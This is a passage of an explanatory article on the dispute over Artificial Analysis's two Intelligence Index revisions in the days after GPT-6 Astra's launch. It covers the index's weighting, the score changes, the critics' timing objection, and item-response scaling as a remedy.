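# The dispute over Artificial Analysis's two index revisions after the GPT-6 Astra launch

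## The index and its three versions in five days

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and publishes the results for people choosing between them. In September 2026 its homepage, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, compared 644 models on capability, speed and price, counting each setting of a model separately. One of its flagship products is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's scores on about ten tests.

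Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched it, and placed it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, the leading model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The company revised the index on 4 September and again on 7 September, and after the second revision the two models were level. People disagree about whether it was updating an ageing set of tests, as already planned, or changing the tests because of the result it had just given. They also disagree about which score describes Astra best.

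### How the index works

The index is for comparing language models. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis calls it a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". The company acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric compares language models more usefully. The tests are mostly in text and in English. Artificial Analysis measures speech and performance in other languages separately.

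Artificial Analysis is a benchmark aggregator, an organisation that runs or collects many tests and combines them into one ranking. It runs the tests itself. Its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, as it stood on 3 September, listed the price of one full run as $3,013.30. "Max" stands for max effort, the setting that allows a model the most reasoning. The headline scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 both use this setting.

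The individual evaluations in the index are called component tests. Version 4.1.1, in force when Astra came out, had nine of them. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,158 academic questions, and CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems. SciCode tests whether models can write programs that solve scientific computing tasks, while AA-LCR tests reasoning over documents totaling roughly 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and the company counts it twice, once for accuracy and once for how well a model avoids making things up.

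In the other three tests, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools before submitting its work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks to be done at a command line. In 𝜏³-Banking, the model handles customer-support requests for a financial firm, looking up the right policy among about 700 documents. In GDPval-AA v2, it has to produce the kinds of files that people in 44 occupations produce at work.

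The weight of a component test is the share of the index that it accounts for. A model's index score is the sum of each component score multiplied by its weight:

index = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here each s is a component score between 0 and 100, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an index has two tests, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.2. Model X scores 90 on A and 60 on B, so its index score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. Model Y scores 90 and 40, which gives 80. The owner of the index then replaces A with a harder test of the same weight, on which X scores 40 and Y scores 45. X drops to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44, and Y drops to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 = 44. Both models have lost almost half their points and the four-point gap between them is gone, though neither model has changed.

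Changing the weights can have a similar effect without adding a new test. If the owner had kept the original A and B but weighted them equally, X would have scored 75 and Y 65, and X's lead would have grown from four points to ten.

Most component scores are percentages, typically the share of tasks that a model gets right on the first attempt, averaged over several runs. GDPval-AA instead uses an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one, and the company calculates the ratings from many such verdicts. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points implies that the stronger side should win about 64% of the time.

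An Elo score has no natural maximum, so it cannot go directly into a weighted average. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the score and divides the result by 2,000, so an Elo of 1,500 becomes 50 points out of 100. A lead of 100 Elo points adds five points on the component test, or three-quarters of a point on the index if the test has a weight of 15%.

Agentic tests also need a harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on launch day that on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test outside the index, Astra had scored 99.9% with a custom harness from OpenAI and 62.7% with the default one. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid this problem by testing all models under the same conditions, but it does change harnesses between versions of a test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran in Terminus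 2, and its successor runs in mini-swe-agent.

A private test set is a set of questions or answers that its owner does not publish, so that developers cannot train or tune their models on them. For CritPt, the solutions stay secret.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The blogger datamager, who studied Artificial Analysis's data in August 2026, set the threshold at about 90% and called GPQA "already dead". On 4 September, the company dropped GPQA Diamond from the index, citing saturation.

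### Why the versions do not share a scale

The same blogger had wanted to know how much the best model had improved since January 2025, but found that the index could not be used to measure this. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though OpenAI's models had advanced from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis had kept adding harder tests, which lowered the weighted average.

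datamager compares this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its questions change every year, and yet a score from 2015 is comparable with one from 2025. The exam's designers manage this with a method known as item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Applied to AI, the method would treat a new test on which every model scores 15% as a hard test, and the models' ability ratings would stay where they were. A plain weighted average has no term for difficulty, so the same result pulls every model's score down.

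Indices of this second kind exist for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating how hard each one is. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Artificial Analysis launched a similar index, the Progress Index, on 27 October 2026, and describes it in its list of indices as one consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. It came out with version 5 of the Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

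Astra has therefore had scores of 61, 55, 53 and 57 in under two months, but that sequence is not evidence that the model got worse and then better. Readers can compare the gap between two models within one version. They can also compare that gap with the one in the next version, but this takes some care because a point is not worth the same in every version.

### From 1 to 7 September 2026

Two other models had entered the top three just before Astra. On 1 September Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Fable 5.1, which it had helped Anthropic evaluate before release, scored 66 and led the index. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. carried the post under the headline *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). A day later Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, behind only Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to a second post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's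 Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

Astra followed on Thursday 3 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) later rewrote its launch report, which is now dated 9 September and gives the scores from the second revision, but Willison had copied the original passage. That passage put Astra at 61, "equal to GPT-5.6 Sol", OpenAI's previous model. This was five points below Fable 5.1 and also below Muse Spark 1.3. The model page from the same day gives the same score, lists version 4.1.1, and ranks Astra eighth among 202 comparable entries.

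Version 4.2 came out the next day. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it an "interim update" that brought forward parts of the planned version 5 to keep pace with new models. It removed GPQA Diamond and added two tests. AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%, gives models office work from simulated projects that last several weeks, and GDP.pdf, with a weight of 10%, tests reasoning over long professional documents.

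The company also shifted weight between its four test categories. The general category rose from 18% to 30%, agents fell from 34% to 30%, and coding and scientific reasoning each fell from 24% to 20%. Fable 5.1 now had 57 points and Astra had 55, four more than Sol.

The company's changelog dates version 4.3 to Monday 7 September. This time the category weights stayed the same. AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows in simulated office applications, replaced 𝜏³-Banking with a weight of 5%, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1 with a weight of 10%. Artificial Analysis reported 53 points each for Fable 5.1 and Astra, 51 for Opus 5, 48 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 47 for Sol.

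After the two revisions, 40% of the index's weight on 7 September came from tests it had not contained on 3 September. That figure counts Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks, as a new test.

| Model | 3 September (v4.1.1) | 4 September (v4.2) | 7 September (v4.3) | Change over both revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 | −8 |
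| Claude Opus 5 | 62 to 66 | – | 51 | −11 to −15 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | – | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 51 | 47 | −14 |
| Fable 5.1's lead over Astra | 5 | 2 | 0 | |

Two entries are inferred. The range for Opus 5 follows from its place between Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1, and Sol's 51 follows from Astra's four-point lead. A dash means that the text of the 4 September announcement contains no score for that model.

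Astra's score fell at each revision, but it lost the least of the five models in the table. It fell 8 points in total while Fable 5.1 fell 13, which erased Fable 5.1's five-point lead. Astra gained even more on Sol. The two OpenAI models were level on Thursday, and Astra was six points ahead on Monday. The first revision, version 4.2, accounted for three of the five points Astra gained on Fable 5.1 and four of the six it gained on Sol.

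The headline scores are averages rounded to whole numbers, so two scores tied at 53 may still differ by almost a point. The two-point lead of 4 September could have been anything from just over one point to just under three.

The index is a weighted average, so each model's score depends on its own results and on the weights. All the scores can rise or fall together, and in these five days they all fell. Press coverage of the revisions included the remark that when one model goes up, others must go down, which is true of ranks but not of scores. Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 were ahead of Astra on 3 September and behind it on 7 September, but Astra did not gain the points they lost.

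In the Elo-based tests, a model's rating depends on its contests with other models. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's Elo score for the index when it adds the model, so a strong new model does not lower the index scores of older ones. The company can still reset the Elo scale for every model at once, as it did for GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase in version 4.2.

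## Artificial Analysis's explanation

Artificial Analysis argued in its announcements of versions 4.2 and 4.3 that the index needed the changes and that they could not wait for version 5. Neither announcement has a byline, and Micah Hill-Smith, the company's chief executive, does not appear to have commented publicly on the timing.

### The case for an interim update

Artificial Analysis said that by September it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months, and that version 4 was eight months old. It had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through the recent run of major launches, which kept new models comparable with slightly older ones. But the company felt that models were now advancing so quickly that the index needed an immediate update to stay useful. It said it planned more incremental releases soon.

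*Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a company post of 17 July, lists the launches of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. The number of labs with a model scoring above 50 rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. Three more leading models reached the index in the first three days of September. At that rate, almost any update would fall within days of a launch. Waiting for version 5 would have kept the old tests in place for another 53 days.

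When it released version 4.3, Artificial Analysis also argued that each change in the two versions "stands on its own merits". By this argument, replacing a test with a better one is an improvement whichever model gains from it. The company listed as merits a closer resemblance to real-world problems, more private test sets and less saturation.

The grading repairs in version 4.2 are the easiest changes to defend, because they fixed faults that were worth correcting whatever the effect on the ranking. Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long documents. In SciCode, it had been failing correct programs that ran slowly, so it raised the time limit from 60 seconds to 300.

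The new tests also look more like real work than the ones they replaced. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing AA-Briefcase's tasks. A model has to find what it needs among hundreds of files, including emails, Slack messages and meeting transcripts that sometimes contradict each other, and produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, consists of multiple-choice questions. AutomationBench-AA covers finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support, whereas 𝜏³-Banking covered only the support desk of one financial firm. Artificial Analysis also changed the harness for Terminal-Bench to one it described in a post on X as minimal and not tied to any particular model.

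The argument from private tests is sound too, but it applies to only half of the new material. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which are private, make up 20% of version 4.3, and the public GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 make up another 20%. Still, the company said version 4.2 doubled the private share of the whole index to 40%, and the published weights imply a slightly larger increase, from 18%. AA-Briefcase accounted for 15 of those 22 added percentage points, and the rest came from giving more weight to two tests already in the index, CritPt and AA-Omniscience.

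Saturation explains much less of the change. Version 4.2 moved 34 percentage points of weight between tests, but GPQA Diamond, the only test the company dropped because of saturation, had a weight of just 6%. The biggest cuts were to GDPval-AA (from 20% to 10%), 𝜏³-Banking (from 14% to 5%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 16% to 10%). The announcement did not call any of these three saturated, but all are public, so the cuts fit the aim of relying more on private tests.

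The replacement benchmarks leave models plenty of room to improve. In the company's first published results, the best model met every criterion on 33% of the GDP.pdf tasks, passed 59% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and fully completed 42% of the AutomationBench-AA workflows. When AA-Briefcase came out in June, the leading model met all the criteria on only 3% of its tasks.

### Earlier revisions of the index

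Artificial Analysis had run the index this way before. The version history in its methodology goes back to January 2024, and the company made the 2026 revisions for much the same reasons as the September ones.

In January, version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tests.

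Version 4.1 followed on 16 June. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was shifting the index toward agentic work. It updated three tests and removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, because the leading models had become too hard to tell apart on it. The announcement did not mention private tests or gaming. But the company was already concerned about both, since two days later it stressed that all 91 scored tasks in AA-Briefcase were private.

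Version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, was a patch that updated 𝜏³-Banking and introduced a newer AI model to grade three of the tests. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described the change as minor, one of its "regular updates". Claude Opus 5 stayed in first place with 63 points. This version was still in use when Astra came out, so Opus 5 presumably still had 63 points on 3 September, which would mean it lost 12 over the two revisions.

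The June revision is the most useful precedent because it also came soon after a major launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and a day later Artificial Analysis reported that the model was nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best. A week after the launch, Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55. The June revision therefore left the new model's lead intact, while the September revision closed a five-point gap.

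Artificial Analysis released four versions of the index in September, compared with three in the previous eight months. About five months passed between versions 4.0 and 4.1, and another 80 days passed before version 4.2, with only the August patch in between. Version 4.3 came three days later, and two smaller updates to the grading followed before the end of the month.

Artificial Analysis had previously released two versions of the index less than three days apart. Version 2.1, released on 5 August 2025, added IFBench and AIME 2025 and dropped two older mathematics tests. Version 2.2 replaced it the next day and added AA-LCR. On 4 September the company had at least warned that more releases were coming, though it had not named the tests or given a date.

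### What version 5 kept and dropped

Artificial Analysis kept all four of the new September tests in version 5, released on 27 October. This gives some support to the claim that the September changes were part of an existing plan. If the company had picked the tests only to get through an awkward week, it might well have dropped some of them seven weeks later.

| Component test | v4.1 (16 June) | v4.2 (4 September) | v4.3 (7 September) | v5 (27 October) |
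|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (2.1) | 10% (2.1) | 10% (4.0) | 10% (4.0) |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15% (v1.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% (HLE-Diamond) |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% (v2, hard subset) |
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
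| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15% |
| Private share | 18% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The weights also support the company's explanation, since nearly all of those set in September's version 4.2 reappeared in version 5. Version 5 uses later editions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, with exactly the weights the earlier editions had in version 4.2. The exception is GDP.pdf, whose weight the company halved after seven weeks. This continuity matters because the reweighting was the part of version 4.2 most open to suspicion, as an index's owner can change weights without building or buying anything.

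Version 5 was also a thorough overhaul. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had removed every component behind Astra's first score or replaced it with a newer edition. It had also added two demanding tests. FrontierCode 2.0 grades changes to real software projects on whether a maintainer would accept them, and Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific research tasks. Changes on this scale seem more likely to have taken months of work than to have begun in September.

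Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR from version 4.3, the same three tests whose grading or sampling it had repaired on 4 September. Later that month it had also given GDPval-AA newer AI judges and then a new method of calculating the ratings. This work could make sense even if the company already meant to drop the tests, because an interim version still needs accurate scores and GDPval-AA continues as a separate test outside the index. The company may instead have known in early September what it wanted to add but not yet decided what to remove. Both explanations are compatible with its claim at the time, which was only that it was bringing forward some of the planned changes. It kept the tests it had presented as early parts of version 5.

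I would not rely too heavily on this match, however, since version 5 came out after the dispute. If Artificial Analysis had chosen its tests in a hurry, it would have had a motive to keep them, because dropping them in October would have looked like an admission that it had rushed. The weights may also have carried over because nobody saw a reason to change them.

Some evidence dates from before 3 September and so avoids this problem. The company published AA-Briefcase on 18 June, 11 weeks before adding it to the index. It was using the test on new models by 22 July, when it reported a rating of 836 for Inkling, a model from the American lab Thinking Machines, in *How Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026). The research papers on AutomationBench and GDP.pdf date from April and July. So at least three of the four tests existed well before anyone had a score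 for Astra.

The company had probably prepared its own versions of them by then, too. AutomationBench-AA uses a private set of tasks from the software company Zapier, but Artificial Analysis devised its own scoring rule. It divided the checks in each task into objectives that the model must achieve and guardrails that it must not break, and a model that breaks any guardrail scores zero. All of that is unlikely to have been done in the weekend between versions 4.2 and 4.3. Good tests are generally slow to build. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer playbook for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

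The company gave no public sign that it had already chosen these tests for the index. The June announcement of AA-Briefcase compares the test's results with the index but does not mention adding the test, and the August patch notes do not mention a version 5. The first public mention of version 5 seems to be the 4 September announcement. A list of tests and weights published in August would have settled the question.

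Such a list would still not have explained the date, because the company could have carried out the same plan in late August, on 4 September or all at once in October. The company did not claim to have fixed the date in advance. It pointed to the pace of the past few weeks, but the pace had been just as high in July, when the company took it as a reason to leave the index alone.

On a charitable reading, the two are consistent, because a company that holds back updates during a cluster of launches will release them once the cluster is over, and 4 September was the day after the last of that week's three launches. But waiting gave readers very little of the stability that was supposed to justify it. Fable 5.1's score of 66 was current for three days, and Astra's 61 for one. If the update was nearly ready, the company could have held Astra's score for a day and published it on the new version.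 It has not said when it chose 4 September, or whether it already had Astra's result when it did.

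## The objection to changing a test after seeing the result

The main objection to the September revisions is about the order of events, not the quality of the new tests. Artificial Analysis published a surprising score for Astra on Thursday, changed the index on Friday and again on Monday, and ended up with a score closer to what people had expected.

### What the critics argued

Programmers discussed version 4.2 in an online forum soon after it came out. They argued from the public timeline, so their comments are not evidence of what happened inside Artificial Analysis. One commenter said that the update gave OpenAI a boost and would have looked better if it had come before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra. The commenter was careful not to call the changes inaccurate or improper, and guessed that Artificial Analysis would say there is never a perfect time.

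Others went further. One argued that the company acted because its index looked bad, having put Astra level with Sol and below Opus 5 while users and other benchmarks rated Astra much higher. Another agreed that the old index was poor, since Astra was clearly better than Sol, but thought it unscientific to rush out a new one that matched people's expectations.

That last argument is the hardest to answer, because those who make it accept that the old tests were flawed. People consult an independent tester to learn things they do not already believe. If the owner of an index adjusts it whenever it contradicts common opinion, the index will end up matching common opinion. On 3 September Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's new flagship was no more capable overall than the model it replaced, but that finding stood for one day. Independent testers exist to report unwelcome findings of this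 kind.

Another commenter challenged the index's stated precision and wanted to see the data behind it. The company had estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats on certain models. That estimate covers only how much a score varies by chance when the same tests are repeated. It doesn't include the effect of the choice of tests, which moved the gap between the two leading models by five points in September.

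### Three claims that need different proof

A critic of the timing might mean that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI, that it changed the index because Astra's score looked wrong, or that the timing weakens the new result regardless of intent.

To show that Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI, a critic would need evidence such as messages between the companies or an internal instruction to raise Astra's score. The new ranking is not enough, because an honest repair of an index that underrated Astra would also have raised its rank. A commercial tie would give Artificial Analysis a reason to favour OpenAI but would not show that anyone acted on it. The commenters who raised the timing did not accuse the company of wanting to help OpenAI.

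Two of them said that the company changed the index because the result looked wrong. This could be true even if the company had long planned version 5, as it says, because Astra's score could still have decided the date. The claim depends on whether the company would have released version 4.2 on 4 September if Astra had scored 67 and taken first place. Internal records showing when it chose that date, and whether it knew Astra's score by then, would probably settle this.

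The timing makes this claim plausible, but the second revision, version 4.3, fits it less well. By then Astra was already second and four points ahead of Sol, so the most awkward part of the result was gone. Artificial Analysis revised the index again anyway, and described the release as a continuation of the version 5 rollout.

The claim that the timing weakens the result requires no evidence about motive. It rests on the fact that the company knew Astra's score when it released version 4.2 and had not publicly committed to the tests, the weights or the date. Even if it had privately chosen the date in August, it could have called off the release after seeing the score. This claim is the best supported of the three but proves the least. A ranking from tests chosen after the fact deserves less confidence than one from tests fixed in advance, but it may still be correct.

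### How honest corrections can produce a biased result

Bias can arise without bad faith. Suppose the company running a test expects a new model to beat its rivals, but the model scores lower than expected. Staff look for a fault in the test and find one, because any large test has some. They correct it, the score rises to a level that looks reasonable, and they stop looking. If the first score had matched their expectations, they would not have looked. The company therefore fixes faults that lowered the score but leaves in any that raised it.

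Correcting a test after seeing the result can make the published gap between two models less accurate, even if every correction is right. Suppose a new model, N, and its rival, R, each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects six of N's correct answers and four of R's. N scores 64 and R scores 66. The staff expected N to win, so they check only N's rejected answers, find all six mistakes and raise its score to 70. N now leads by four points, whereas R had led by two, although the two models are equally good.

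Checking both models' answers would prevent this error, but it would not remove the bias if the company checks only after a surprise. Suppose that in 100 launches each new model is exactly as good as its rival, but faults in the tests put half of the new models five points ahead and half five points behind. The company expects new models to win, so it accepts the wins. It investigates the losses, finds every fault and corrects those results to ties.

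| When the company checks | Average lead of new models | Wrong results out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 |
| Only after a loss | 2.5 points | 50 |
| Every time | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the losses halves the number of wrong results, but it also gives new models an undeserved average lead. So the company's defence and the critics' objection can both be correct. Each change may improve the index on its own, as Artificial Analysis said, while the changes together bias it toward what people already believed.

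The grading repairs in version 4.2 are not much like the example of N and R, because a corrected answer key applies to every model. The example of the 100 launches is closer, since it depends on when a company decides to look. Even if Artificial Analysis had chosen its new tests long before, it could still have biased the published ranking by introducing them early after an odd result and delaying them after an expected one.

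Changes to weights are harder to check than corrections to an answer key. A wrong answer key is wrong whoever benefits, and anyone who can see the question can check it. There is no such check for whether office work should count for 15% or 25% of intelligence, so an owner who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks sensible has no other way to know when to stop.

The June revision left Claude Fable 5's lead intact, which is some evidence against the critics' simplest claim, that Artificial Analysis revises its index only after surprising results. One case is not enough to show that it regularly makes revisions at other times.

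### Investigating anomalies, and the case for a timetable

One commenter defended the company by pointing out that scientists often change their methods in response to results, because results can reveal flaws in an experiment. Someone whose thermometer reads 30 degrees in a freezer would check it rather than keep using it for the sake of consistency.

Astra's first score was odd enough to investigate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a different set of benchmarks, separated the two OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Lee reported 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. A tester would be careless to ignore such a disagreement, but can't learn from it which changes to make or when to stop.

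The same commenter accepted that tweaking a test only after a bad result creates bias, and suggested that the company commit in advance to re-examining the index whatever the results showed, for example by updating it at fixed intervals. Pleasing results would then get the same scrutiny as embarrassing ones. A timetable would also address the reply that there is never a perfect time to update the index, because nobody could read much into a date the company had announced months earlier, even if it fell next to a launch.

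I think the proposal is good but incomplete, because a timetable fixes when the company revises the index but not what it changes. When that day came, its staff would still know how every leading model scores on every candidate test. To keep them from choosing changes with those scores in mind, the company would have to announce the new tests and weights some time before they take effect, ideally before the next models arrive. It could announce private tests without revealing any questions.

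A strict timetable would also leave known faults in the index until the next scheduled update. The company could avoid most of this problem by correcting clear errors at once and saving changes to tests and weights for the scheduled updates. It could also publish scores from the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, which would have given one forum commenter the comparison they were looking for when they asked how to see the previous version.

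Artificial Analysis has instead kept its discretion, and it set no dates for the further releases it promised on 4 September. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also allows it to change the reference parameters that convert AA-Briefcase ratings into index points. It can do so as models progress, so that the test can still distinguish between them, but the provision gives no dates for these changes either.

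### The index as a record over time

Another objection is that a ranking rebuilt twice within a week is of little use for tracking progress. Doubts about using the index this way predate the September dispute. In May, Blockchain.News' *Artificial Analysis index debated in 2026* (2026) covered a forecast that one of OpenAI's GPT models would score 90 on the index by 2029. It reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, thought the index useful for comparing models but not for following trends. The September revisions lowered the top score from 66 to 53 in five days, so anyone projecting when it would reach 90 would have had to start again.

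Changes of scale can also distort comparisons between groups of models. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, it reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, meaning one that developers can download and run themselves, had widened from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models that developers could already download were 26 points behind. The same announcement shows that gaps also widened between different effort settings of the same model. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it doubled from 10 to 20. If the open-weights gap had stretched by similar proportions, it would have grown from 3 points to somewhere between 4 and 6. The rest of the increase could come from newer models, from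 tests that suit open-weights models less well, or from both, and the two headline figures are not enough to tell which.

A revision can also leave old models without updated scores. The website Globaia used the Intelligence Index for a chart of the AI race since 2023, but switched to Epoch's index in November 2026. It said it switched because version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models.

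A revision that left the ranking of models unchanged could still do harm, because a set of tests can rank models well and still give a misleading trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how quickly the price of AI falls at constant quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but the estimated rate of decline changed by 0.49 log points a year.

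### How far the Progress Index answers the objection

Artificial Analysis answers the complaint about trends with its Progress Index. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, made with item response theory. Epoch's index uses a related method and shows how the approach works.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. Benchmarks also have a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. In the standard form of item response theory, these combine as follows:

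expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, explains that accuracy should rise roughly in a straight line with capability over much of the range, with the curve flattening as scores approach 0% or 100%.

Suppose a model has a capability of 1 and both tests have a slope of 1. The model should score 73% on an old test with a difficulty of 0 and 27% on a new test with a difficulty of 2. If the new test replaced the old one, a plain average would fall sharply, while the fitted index would leave the model's capability at 1.

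This works only if enough models have taken both tests. Without that overlap, a low score could come from either a hard test or a weak model, with no way to calculate which. An index that covers several years therefore needs a chain of models linking the old tests to the new ones.

On such a scale, Fable 5.1 would not have lost 13 points in the September revisions merely because the new tests were harder. The Progress Index therefore addresses the complaint about trends. The company's trends page now uses it to chart capability over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

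The Progress Index is a weaker answer to the complaint about changing tests after a result, because somebody still has to choose which tests go into it. Item response theory puts different tests on a common scale, but it does not determine what a general index should measure. The choice of tests can change which model leads. In Lee's figures, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points across all of Epoch's benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone.

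Fitted scores can change too. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia warns that this can shift earlier scores by a few points. Epoch also says it may revisit the two models that fix its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A shift of a few points could matter when only four separate Astra from Sol, though the gaps would not change if every model's score moved equally. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* criticizes Epoch's index for this instability and recommends a framework called ADeLe, in which adding new models leaves existing scores unchanged. The stability of the Progress Index will depend on how often Artificial Analysis refits it and whether it keeps the earlier estimates on display.

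### The rewritten launch report

Statistical methods cannot preserve a finding that its publisher has overwritten. Artificial Analysis rewrote its launch report on Astra and put the new text, dated 9 September, at the same address as the original. The new version opens with the statement that Astra "ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1" in both of the company's flagship indices, at lower cost.

The original text was more mixed. OODA Loop's news brief *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces its opening. Artificial Analysis had written that Astra made significant gains in the Coding Agent Index, its separate ranking of programming agents, where it equalled Claude Fable 5. On the Intelligence Index, Astra performed about as well as Sol with fewer tokens, but its higher prices outweighed the saving. Willison preserved the heading "Sits beside GPT-5.6 Sol in Intelligence".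 In the new text, Astra is six points ahead of Sol on the Intelligence Index and equals the newer Fable 5.1 on the Coding Agent Index.

The new date is accurate, and current scores were more useful than obsolete ones to a buyer reading the report on 9 September. But the text omits that it replaced an earlier report and that Astra had first scored 61. On 10 September, the changelog on Artificial Analysis's homepage still listed the report under 3 September, so a reader who followed that link would have found results that did not exist until four days after that date.

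The original finding is also missing from the other obvious places on the site. The announcement of version 4.2 still shows Astra in second place, four points ahead of Sol, but omits that the two had been level the day before. The announcement of version 4.3 gives the tie at 53. The later model page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the version 5 score of 57. Readers have to rely on saved copies and on people who quoted the report at the time for the score of 61 and the five-point deficit.

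The company already has a better way of handling this. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index on 25 September, it noted on the article that the text and results were the originals from launch, and linked to a leaderboard for current scores. The same notice on the Astra report would have kept the first result available without misleading readers who wanted the latest one.

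## Whether the changes favoured GPT-6 Astra

The two revisions helped Astra, which gained on both of the models people most often compared it with. Scores on the individual tests show roughly where the gains came from. For example, a seven-point lead on a test with a 10% weight adds 0.7 points to a model's lead on the index.

By this calculation, most of Astra's gain relative to Sol came from the four new tests. Its gain relative to Fable 5.1 probably came more from old tests that Artificial Analysis dropped, regraded or gave less weight.

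### The gaps before rounding

OpenAI included the Intelligence Index in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), although the index placed Astra behind three Claude models. The post gives the scores to one decimal place: 65.7 for Fable 5.1, 63.1 for Opus 5, 62.1 for the older Fable 5, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra was therefore 4.5 points before rounding, and Astra led Sol by 0.3 points.

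If Artificial Analysis's confidence interval of less than ±1% means up to one index point either way, the gap between two models has a margin of error of up to about 1.4 points, because independent errors combine as √(1² + 1²). Fable 5.1's original lead was far too large to be due to chance. Its two-point lead in version 4.2 might be due to chance, because the scores are rounded and the unrounded gap could be smaller than the margin of error.

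### What version 4.2 added

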